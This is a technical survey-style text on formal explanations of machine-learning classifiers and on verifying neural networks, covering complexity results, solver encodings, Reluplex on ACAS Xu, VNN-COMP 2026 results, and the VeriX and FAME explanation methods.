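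Monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class, are easy for a different reason. Marques-Silva's survey describes an algorithm that keeps two copies of the instance. To free a feature, it sets that feature to its minimum in one copy and its maximum in the other. If both copies get the same class, so does every input between them. The algorithm needs only two predictions per feature and doesn't use the model's internals, so it would work on a large neural network that is guaranteed to be monotonic.

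Smallest explanations are still hard to find for monotonic classifiers. Such a classifier can consist of a list of requirements of the form "at least one of these features". For an input that has every feature, a smallest explanation is then a smallest hitting set of the list, which is NP-hard to find.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers assign an input the most common class among the k most similar training examples. Marques-Silva cites a 2025 paper on these classifiers among the results showing that finding one explanation can take only polynomial time.

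### Why one explanation can be as hard as satisfiability

Audemard and colleagues prove hardness by turning a satisfiability problem into a request for an explanation. They start with any formula α over the variables x₁ to xₙ₋₁, written as a list of clauses, and add a variable xₙ. They then build a classifier that outputs 1 when α is true and at least one of the n variables is 0, and ask why the input with every variable equal to 1 gets class 0.

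If α has no solution, the classifier always outputs 0, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. If α has a solution, that solution together with xₙ = 0 gets class 1, so the empty set is not an explanation. A fast program for finding one abductive explanation would therefore give a fast way to decide satisfiability, by checking whether the explanation is empty.

The last step is to write this classifier as a model of each kind without making it much larger. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. For this classifier, it needs one rule per clause, "if every condition in this clause fails, output 0", followed by "otherwise output 1". A random forest can use the clause trees described earlier. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues build logic gates from neurons. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x",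 and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)) computes "x₁ and … and xₖ".

Audemard and colleagues find that "minimum-cardinality explanations", one of the nine queries, are tractable for trees. This does not contradict the table, where smallest abductive explanations are NP-hard, because the two kinds of explanation are different. A minimum-cardinality explanation is a single input of the same class that keeps as few of the instance's "yes" features as possible and turns the rest to "no". Unlike an abductive explanation, it guarantees the class for only that one input.

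### Explaining a model on average

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, ask which of these problems become easier when an explanation needs to hold only with a given probability δ. For a single instance, a set of features then counts as sufficient if fixing them keeps the class with probability at least δ while the other features vary at random. The answer in this case is discouraging. Fixing an extra feature can lower the probability, so deletion no longer works reliably.

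The loan tree shows how adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. With incomes divided into three bands, at 20 and 30, there are twelve kinds of applicant, and the tree refuses seven of them. One refused applicant has an income of 25, a permanent position and no repaid loan. If all twelve kinds are equally likely, the probability of a refusal with nothing fixed is 7/12, or about 0.58. Fixing the permanent position lowers it to 0.5, because a permanent position favours acceptance. If δ is 0.55, the empty set is sufficient and {PP} is not. Earlier work had shown that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

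Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when the probability is averaged over all instances, because fixing a feature never lowers the average. In the loan tree, fixing the position raises it from about 0.51 to 0.53. Deletion therefore finds a minimal set for the model as a whole, and takes polynomial time for a decision tree with independent features. If the probabilities come from a finite data set, it also takes polynomial time for any model that makes fast predictions, including a neural network.

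That last result is weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the data set. If everyone in the data has a different income, fixing a person's income leaves only that person to compare against. Income alone then passes the test perfectly, regardless of how the model uses it.

### Compiling a model once to answer many questions

The decision diagrams of Shih and colleagues are an example of knowledge compilation, in which a program rewrites the classifier once and every later query runs on the new form. Three forms are common:

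- An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a decision diagram over yes/no variables in which every path tests the variables in the same order.
- A d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) is a formula built with "and" and "or", in which only single variables can be negated. Parts joined by "and" share no variables, and parts joined by "or" can never be true together.
- A sentential decision diagram (SDD) is more general than an OBDD and more restricted than a d-DNNF. It divides the variables into groups according to a fixed tree instead of a fixed order.

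The two restrictions on a d-DNNF make counting simple: multiply at each "and" and add at each "or". The loan tree accepts an applicant in three cases that never overlap:

(I > 30 and PP) or (I > 30 and not PP and R) or (20 < I ≤ 30 and R).

With three income bands, the first case covers two kinds of applicant, because R can take either value. The second covers one and the third covers two, which gives the five accepted kinds. The original formula would have counted some applicants twice, because someone with a high income can have both a permanent position and a repaid loan.

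Marques-Silva's survey reports that finding one abductive or contrastive explanation takes polynomial time on a d-DNNF. Finding a smallest abductive explanation remains NP-hard, because it is NP-hard for decision trees over yes/no features, which are d-DNNFs.

The risk is that the compiled form becomes enormous. Consider the formula

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ).

An OBDD that tests each x just before its y needs 2n test nodes. If it tests all the x variables before any y, it needs a separate node for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of x values, because each combination leaves a different condition on the y variables. For n = 20, the first order needs 40 nodes and the second needs over a million. A better order does not always help. If one could quickly compile every random forest into a d-DNNF, one could answer NP-hard queries in polynomial time by compiling first.

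Audemard and colleagues see compilation as worth developing because the nine queries are hard. Marques-Silva, whose own methods mostly use solvers, regards compilation's exponential worst case as common in practice. Most compilation work also covers only models with two classes and yes/no features. Compilation makes most sense for a small model that will be queried many times, especially for counting. For a few explanations of a large forest, calling a solver directly is safer.

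### What solvers manage on forests and boosted trees

To explain a random forest with a SAT solver, a program creates one variable for each condition, such as "I > 30", and adds clauses that link the conditions on each path to that tree's vote. More clauses count the votes and require a class other than the predicted one to win. Logic alone is enough only if each tree casts one vote, and forests that average their trees' probabilities also need arithmetic. Marques-Silva reports that such encodings can explain forests with thousands of nodes, a size typical of practical use, and that they did so faster than heuristic explanation tools.

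The numerical weights in boosted trees suit MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying every hard constraint while maximizing the total weight of the soft constraints satisfied. Suppose one tree contributes +0.4 if income is over 30 and −0.3 otherwise, another contributes +0.2 for a repaid loan and −0.3 otherwise, and the model accepts applicants with a positive total. To test whether an income of 35 is sufficient for acceptance, the solver finds the lowest total possible at that income. The lowest total is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the income alone guarantees acceptance. A repaid loan alone does not, because the total can still fall to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

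In this example, each tree reaches its minimum independently. In a real model, the lowest leaves of two trees may require incompatible values of the same feature, so adding up the separate minima can make a sufficient set look insufficient. MaxSAT solvers search for the lowest total that an actual input can produce. According to Marques-Silva, such solvers have made it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles. As an indication of running time, the SMT experiments on boosted trees described earlier took at most a few seconds on average to list every explanation of a prediction on most data sets.

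ReLU networks have almost the same entries in the table as forests, but solvers do far worse on them. In 2022, Marques-Silva put the limit for explanations that cover all inputs at networks of a few tens of neurons. Reviewing the field in 2026, he saw no observable improvement over the first experiments, from 2019.

### Do readable models need computed explanations?

Many researchers recommend decision trees for high-stakes decisions because people can read the whole model. The path an input takes through the tree already gives a reason for the decision, so users don't need a second program to explain it, whose explanation might be wrong.

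Izza and colleagues object that paths often contain irrelevant tests. Suppose the loan tree accepts someone with an income of 35, no permanent position and a repaid loan. The path tests all three features, but the income and the repaid loan alone guarantee acceptance. A reader of the path might conclude that lacking a permanent position helped.

A path in a decision tree can test arbitrarily many more features than are needed to explain its prediction. Any tree that computes "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" must have a path on which the first m − 1 features tested are all 0 and the last is 1. The last feature alone guarantees the result, so the other m − 1 are redundant. Izza and colleagues also measured redundancy in trees, at most six levels deep, that a commercial tool for interpretable models had learned. On a car-evaluation data set, 86% of the paths contained at least one redundant feature, and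 on average 45% of the features on those paths were redundant. A third of the paths were affected on census income data, and only 1% on a letter-recognition data set. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be both accurate and small, between 55% and 75% of the paths were affected.

Redundant tests can also hide mistakes. Marques-Silva's survey discusses a decision tree, adapted from a medical publication, that was meant to diagnose meningococcal meningitis without invasive tests. The tree's abductive explanations show that it predicts the disease for every patient over five who lives in a rural area, even if they have none of the symptoms it tests for. This fault is easy to miss when reading the paths one at a time, even though the tree fits on a page.

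In 2026 Marques-Silva called the proposals to use interpretable models "largely discredited", which goes too far. A path with redundant tests is still a correct reason for the decision, since its conditions always guarantee the class, and removing the redundancy takes negligible time because the model is a tree. Marques-Silva also equates interpretability with short explanations, and the measurements are counts of features, not tests of how well people understand the trees. Decision lists give a stronger reason to doubt that interpretable models are readable. Their rules look as simple as a tree's paths, but each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail, and finding even one abductive explanation is NP-hard.

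## Verifying a property of a neural network

A verifier takes a network and a specification, which states what the network must output on a set of inputs, and tries to prove that the network complies or to find a counterexample. Solvers can explain a prediction for all possible inputs only if the ReLU network has no more than a few tens of neurons. Verifiers work on much larger networks, largely because the set of inputs they check is usually small.

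### Writing a specification

A specification consists of a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

The most common specification is local robustness, which says that small changes to an input v must not change its class c. Here X contains every input whose features each differ from those of v by at most some ε. In an image, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by two of its 255 steps. The condition P, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) write it in *FAME*, is that c keeps the highest score:

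f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other class i.

Holding some features fixed and letting the rest vary turns this into a test of whether the fixed features explain the prediction.

Other specifications come from knowledge of the task. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, scores five possible advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. In one of the rules that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked in *Reluplex*, X covers encounters in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, and P requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

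Some properties compare a network's outputs on two inputs. Monotonicity requires that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. A simple fairness rule requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, although a network could satisfy it and still discriminate through a feature correlated with sex. A verifier can check such properties by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues used this method for global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs, and could prove it only for small networks.

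The general form is not specific to neural networks. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) also uses it for decision trees, random forests and polynomial models, in a tool that Intel has applied to hardware design.

### Encoding a ReLU with a switch and bounds

The MILP encoding of the running example, with its on/off switch s, extends to any ReLU neuron whose input has known limits. If h = ReLU(z) and z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the four inequalities become

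h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

In the running example, f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), let x lie between 0.5 and 1.5. For the second neuron, z = x − 1 then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the last two inequalities become h ≤ 0.5s and h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − s).

Tight bounds make the search faster. MILP solvers first let s take any value between 0 and 1, and use the result to discard groups of settings. At z = 0, the correct output is h = 0, but a fractional s allows h to reach 0.25 if the bounds on z are ±0.5, and 500 if they are ±1,000. The larger range is too loose to help the solver discard many settings.

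### Why verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in its arguments for both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of which neurons are on and which are off as evidence for a "yes" answer. Given the pattern, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a matching counterexample or show that none exists. They don't use the counterexample itself as evidence because its coordinates are real numbers, and the original proof did not show that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to write them down. Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons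 stays below a fixed limit.

The other half turns satisfiability into verification. Take a formula in which each clause has three conditions, q₁, q₂ and q₃, each equal to 0 or 1. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The outputs of n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold, so a verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches n can also tell whether the formula has a solution.

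This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts fractions. The clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" contradict each other, yet x = 0.5 makes both expressions equal 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, but their condition still allows 0.5. One that works is

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5,

because the left side is the distance between x and 0.5, so only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Using shallower networks does not avoid the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

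### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits for each neuron from the limits of the previous layer, without searching. Suppose the specification for the running example is f(x) ≥ −1.2 for x between 0.5 and 1.5. The simplest version uses plain intervals:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. f therefore lies between −1.5 + 0 = −1.5 and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

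The true range is [−1, −0.5]. The computed range contains it but is three times as wide. Its lower limit of −1.5 comes from combining x = 1.5 in the first neuron with x ≤ 1 in the second, but no single input satisfies both conditions. Since −1.2 lies inside the computed range, the intervals do not determine whether the specification holds.

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of x. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, the verifier encloses its output between two lines. For the second neuron, with z = x − 1, these are

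αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.25,

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. Using the lower line gives f(x) ≥ −x + α(x − 1). With α = 0, the right side falls to −1.5, as with plain intervals. With α = 1, x cancels out and the bound is exactly −1, which proves the specification. The upper line gives f(x) ≤ −0.5x − 0.25, which is at most −0.5 and so also exact. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds, and some verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

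Even the best slopes can give loose bounds. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but bounding each neuron separately with lines allows an output of up to 0.5.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It can split an input's range, which works well when there are few inputs, or split on whether a neuron is on or off. The verifier stops splitting a part once its bounds prove the specification, and splits the others again. With n undecided neurons there may be 2ⁿ parts, so the bounds must be tight enough to prove most of them early.

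In the running example, suppose the verifier used the flat line, α = 0, and failed. Splitting at x = 1 separates the cases where the second neuron is off and on:

- For x between 0.5 and 1, the neuron is off and f(x) = −x, which is at least −1.
- For x between 1 and 1.5, the neuron is on and f(x) = −x + (x − 1) = −1.

Both results are above −1.2, so the specification holds. The linear bounds are still needed after the split, because plain intervals would again give −1.5 on the right half.

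If the specification is f(x) ≥ −0.8 instead, x = 1 is a counterexample, because f(1) = −1. Many verifiers look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from some input and repeatedly takes small steps that lower the output while staying inside X. Starting from x = 0.6, it raises x until f falls below −0.8.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

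A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false specification, and complete if it settles every query given enough time and memory. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because loose bounds can fail to prove a true specification. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because fixing every neuron as on or off makes the network linear, and a linear program can then settle each case.

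In practice, a complete verifier has a time limit, so it returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout is not evidence that the specification holds or fails. Solver output can be confusing because "unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the specification holds, while "sat" means that the solver found a counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check and can be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs in the verifier. Some tools also use "verified" for weaker claims. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a specification holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound.

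### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, tools for verifying whole networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. During its search, Reluplex lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input, then repairs the mismatch.

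For example, suppose Reluplex must find an x between 0 and 1 for which the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 and then adjusts x to match. This gives a solution without splitting any neuron into on and off cases. The implementation split a neuron this way only after five attempted repairs.

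The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu. An earlier version of the system stored its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds.

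Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, some on many networks and others on only one, for 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. It was slow, taking about 110 hours to prove one rule for 41 networks. Katz and colleagues also ran Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight easier queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the commercial MILP solver Gurobi solved three and the four SMT solvers solved at most two each.

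All but one of the counterexamples concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team reports that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The rule was therefore stricter than necessary. The remaining counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy with the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

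The size of the input set greatly affected running time. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness within a distance of 0.01 in six seconds, but needed about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

Another approach computes a network's linear regions explicitly. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) did this on two-dimensional slices of the input space, which let them draw exact maps of an ACAS Xu network's advisories. One map showed a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Such a map shows all the faulty inputs in a slice, which helps in repairing the network.

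### What verifiers could do in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020, and the organisers now run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools. The main track had 467 networks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit.

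The next table shows the four best tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one. "Errors" includes counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Method | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch-and-bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, MILP, branch-and-bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | bounds that track shared inputs, branch-and-bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
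| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search combined with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | gradient search, then linear bounds without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but just over a quarter as many proofs, which suggests that splitting matters mainly for proofs. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

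Overall shares hide large differences between benchmarks. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
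| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within a limit of about two minutes per instance. These included the instances on which Reluplex had timed out nine years earlier, though the newer tools also ran on more powerful hardware.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is more than a thousand times larger than the transformers, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change, and transformers contain more complicated non-linear operations than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could verify, which makes the scores lower than they would be on ordinary images. But nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose tiny networks raise the overall score. The 94% is therefore not the chance that a verifier will settle a question about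 someone's own network.

Verifiers also tested monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks in a separate track. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances.

### What verified robustness leaves out

Local robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same but not to be correct, so a network that assigns every image to the same class is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

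Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66% when pixels could change by up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy can come from the verifier. A wider version of the first network had a certified accuracy of 60%, but the verifier timed out on 14% of the images after 1,000 seconds each, and some of those may be robust.

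A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the image tested, so each new image needs its own proof. That neighbourhood excludes many ordinary changes, because even a slight tilt that a person would barely notice can change many pixels by large amounts. One benchmark handles this by putting a second network, which produces slanted versions of a digit, in front of a digit classifier. The verifier checks the two networks together, and the guarantee covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

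In safeNLP, a language model turns a sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers, and the verifier checks the network on the smallest box that contains them all. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model itself.

Finally, a correct output does not guarantee a safe system. A proof that an ACAS Xu network gives the right advisory in a certain situation does not cover how both aircraft move afterwards, which also affects whether they collide. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. For simpler control problems, whose state has two to six variables, the cersyve benchmark combines the controller, the system's motion and a safety condition into one network. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 of its instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

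## Explaining a neural network's prediction with a verifier

Computing an abductive explanation that covers the whole input space takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first experiments for their 2018 paper, published at a conference in 2019, on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They trained the networks on twelve data sets with 9 to 32 features. For each data set, the deletion algorithm with a MILP solver took less than a second on average to find an explanation. The explanations kept about 60% of the features.

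Images were much harder to explain. The team trained networks with 15 or 20 neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images from the standard MNIST collection. Finding an explanation took 53 seconds on average, and explanations kept 64% of the pixels on average. SMT solvers found none within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a smallest explanation in that time.

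Ignatiev and colleagues also explained predictions for the Republican whose shortest explanations in Shih and colleagues' work had nine votes each. For four neural networks trained on the same data, the explanations had three to five votes. The team suggests that neural networks may generalise better than the earlier Bayesian classifier. A safer conclusion is that explanation length depends on the model as well as the case.

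Two methods speed up the same algorithm. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) propagates intervals through the network before each solver call. If the intervals prove that the class cannot change, the program frees the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the intervals to find neurons that are always on or always off, and removes their binary variables from the MILP. This cut the time by up to 89%. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) divides a feature's range into slices and simplifies the network separately for each one. This cut the time by up to about 40% on deeper networks, but on small ones the extra work often took more time than it saved.

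Cutting the running time by 89% makes the computation about nine times faster. In the worst case, where each extra neuron can double the running time, this speedup would allow about three more neurons in the same time. Such gains are compatible with Marques-Silva's view in 2026 that explanations covering the whole input space had not observably scaled since the first experiments.

### Explanations that hold only nearby

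Most work on larger networks weakens the guarantee. A set of features X is sufficient within distance ε if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then κ(x) = c.

A distance-restricted explanation is such a set from which no feature can be dropped. The loan applicant with an income of 35, a permanent position and a repaid loan shows how much the distance matters. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so that any ε of at least 1 lets the yes/no features change freely:

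| ε | Incomes covered | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 to 38 | {PP}, {R} |
| 10 | 25 to 45 | {R}, {I, PP} |
| 20 | 15 to 55 | {I, PP}, {I, R} |

At ε = 20, the explanations are the same as without a limit. At ε = 3, they no longer include income, although the tree rejects everyone who earns 20 or less. The short explanation {PP} is correct for applicants with similar incomes, but it would mislead anyone who applied it more widely.

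Distance-restricted explanations are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to v that the network puts in another class. A set of features is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example within ε has the same values as v on those features. A neural-network verifier can therefore carry out each step of the deletion algorithm by answering a local robustness query in which only some features may vary. If there is no adversarial example within ε, the explanation is empty.

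### VeriX and the order of the pixels

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) combines the deletion algorithm with a verifier called Marabou. Whenever Marabou finds a counterexample, the pixel being tested stays in the explanation. The counterexample is an altered image that shows how changing that pixel, together with those already freed, changes the predicted class. The user therefore gets one such image for each pixel in the explanation, without extra computation.

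The order in which pixels are tested strongly affects the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and their explanations mostly covered the lower part of the image. VeriX first blacks out or inverts each pixel in turn and measures how much the network's confidence changes. It then tries to free the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Many of the pixels in these explanations were in the black background, because the network relied on the absence of white there to rule out other digits.

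Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a tool that picks out segments of an image and estimates from samples whether they are enough for the prediction. They overlaid each Anchors explanation on other images 1,000 times. The predicted class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations on MNIST and 15 of 100 on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. The same table in the paper lists VeriX as 100% robust, but VeriX's guarantee covers only small changes in brightness, not replacement of the whole background, which is a much harsher test.

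The algorithm can also use an incomplete verifier, because it keeps any feature it cannot prove irrelevant. The explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. With bound propagation alone, the MNIST explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the average time fell only from 175 seconds to 106.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves both the order in which pixels are tried and the search. Its system, VeriX+, lets one pixel at a time vary by ε and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest lower bounds first. This order takes ε into account, whereas blacking out a pixel usually changes it far more than the explanation allows.

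VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. It uses the verifier to check whether it can free half of them together, and if not, it splits that half and tries again. This binary search gives the same explanation as testing one pixel at a time in the same order, usually with fewer verifier calls. Within each call, the program checks the most likely rival classes first, because one counterexample is enough to end the query. On a small convolutional network for GTSRB, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 and the time from 1,898 seconds to 251.

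The size of an explanation can help indicate whether a prediction is correct. On a fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. On a sample of half correct and half wrong predictions, a simple classifier given the explanation's size and the network's confidence could tell the two apart 82% of the time.

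### Freeing many features at once

Testing every feature separately and then freeing all the irrelevant ones is unsound, although it would be faster because the tests could run in parallel. For the loan applicant with an income of 35, either the permanent position or the repaid loan can be freed without affecting the guarantee on the prediction, but not both. Adding features to an explanation is safer, because a program can look in parallel for all the necessary features, which belong to every explanation.

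FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses bound propagation to free whole batches safely. For each rival class i, it computes a linear upper limit on f_i(x) − f_c(x), the rival's lead over the predicted class c. If the limit is below zero at v, its distance from zero is a budget. Freeing feature j can raise the limit by at most some cost c_ij. Because the limit is linear, these costs add up, so it is safe to free a set A if

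Σ c_ij over all j in A ≤ the budget for class i, for every rival class i.

The paper calls this test a batch certificate. Its worked example has three features and two rival classes:

| | Rival class 1 | Rival class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of feature 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of feature 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Cost of feature 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each feature fits within both budgets by itself, but together they would use 12 against rival class 1, where the budget is 10. Finding the largest set that fits is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are several rival classes. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule that picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Here it frees feature 3, which uses at most 30% of a budget, and then feature 1, which uses at most 40%. Feature 2 then no longer fits. In a single round, the greedy rule came within nine features of the best possible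 batch on average and was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver.

The linear limits are loose when every feature may vary. FAME therefore computes them for inputs that differ from v in at most m features, tries different values of m, and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the limits and repeats. On the convolutional MNIST network, this reduced the average explanation from 190 features to 122. When FAME finds no more batches to free, it tests the remaining features one at a time, again with bound propagation.

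FAME's explanation is minimal only relative to its relaxation, the approximate bounds it uses in place of the network. FAME cannot free any more features using these bounds, but an exact verifier might. The explanation still guarantees the prediction within ε, but a user cannot conclude that every feature in it is needed, whereas they could with a true abductive explanation.

FAME can finish with a run of VeriX+ to remove unnecessary features. Boumazouza and colleagues compared both versions with VeriX+ alone:

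| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on the convolutional GTSRB network. FAME's explanations were not always shorter, contrary to the paper's summary. On the fully connected GTSRB network, they were about 20 features longer. The paper also reports explanations of only 243 features for that network after a single round, although further rounds should only shorten them.

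It is also uncertain whether FAME's explanations are smaller than those of VeriX+ on MNIST. Wu and colleagues report averages of about 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ on the two MNIST networks at the same ε. Boumazouza and colleagues got 280 and 160 when they ran it, and do not explain the difference. By Wu and colleagues' figures, FAME's explanations would be larger than those of VeriX+.

### What a narrow guarantee tells a user

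These experiments used ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A freed pixel can change by about 13 of its 255 brightness steps on MNIST, and by fewer than three on GTSRB. All the freed pixels can change at once, but none can turn from black to white. The guarantee does not cover a shadow, a sticker or a differently written digit.

Calling a freed pixel "irrelevant" is misleading, because a traffic-sign network might depend heavily on a pixel and still keep its prediction when that pixel changes by 1%. The explanation mainly shows which pixels must stay fixed for the prediction to hold under slight noise. That is useful for studying robustness, but it doesn't explain why the network read the sign as a 30 mph limit.

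Explanations can become empty as a network becomes more robust. Wu and colleagues trained a second MNIST network on adversarial examples, and the share of correctly classified images for which no change within ε could alter the class rose from 4% to 52%. The explanations for those images are empty, and the averages above exclude them. A larger ε would give non-empty explanations but make the queries harder.

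The networks were also small. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons, so they were no larger than the networks in the first experiments. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels, with ε = 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed about five pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. Yet the paper reports an average of only 241 for the complete procedure, which should free at least as many as the repeated rounds. By either figure, more than half of the image remained in the explanation.

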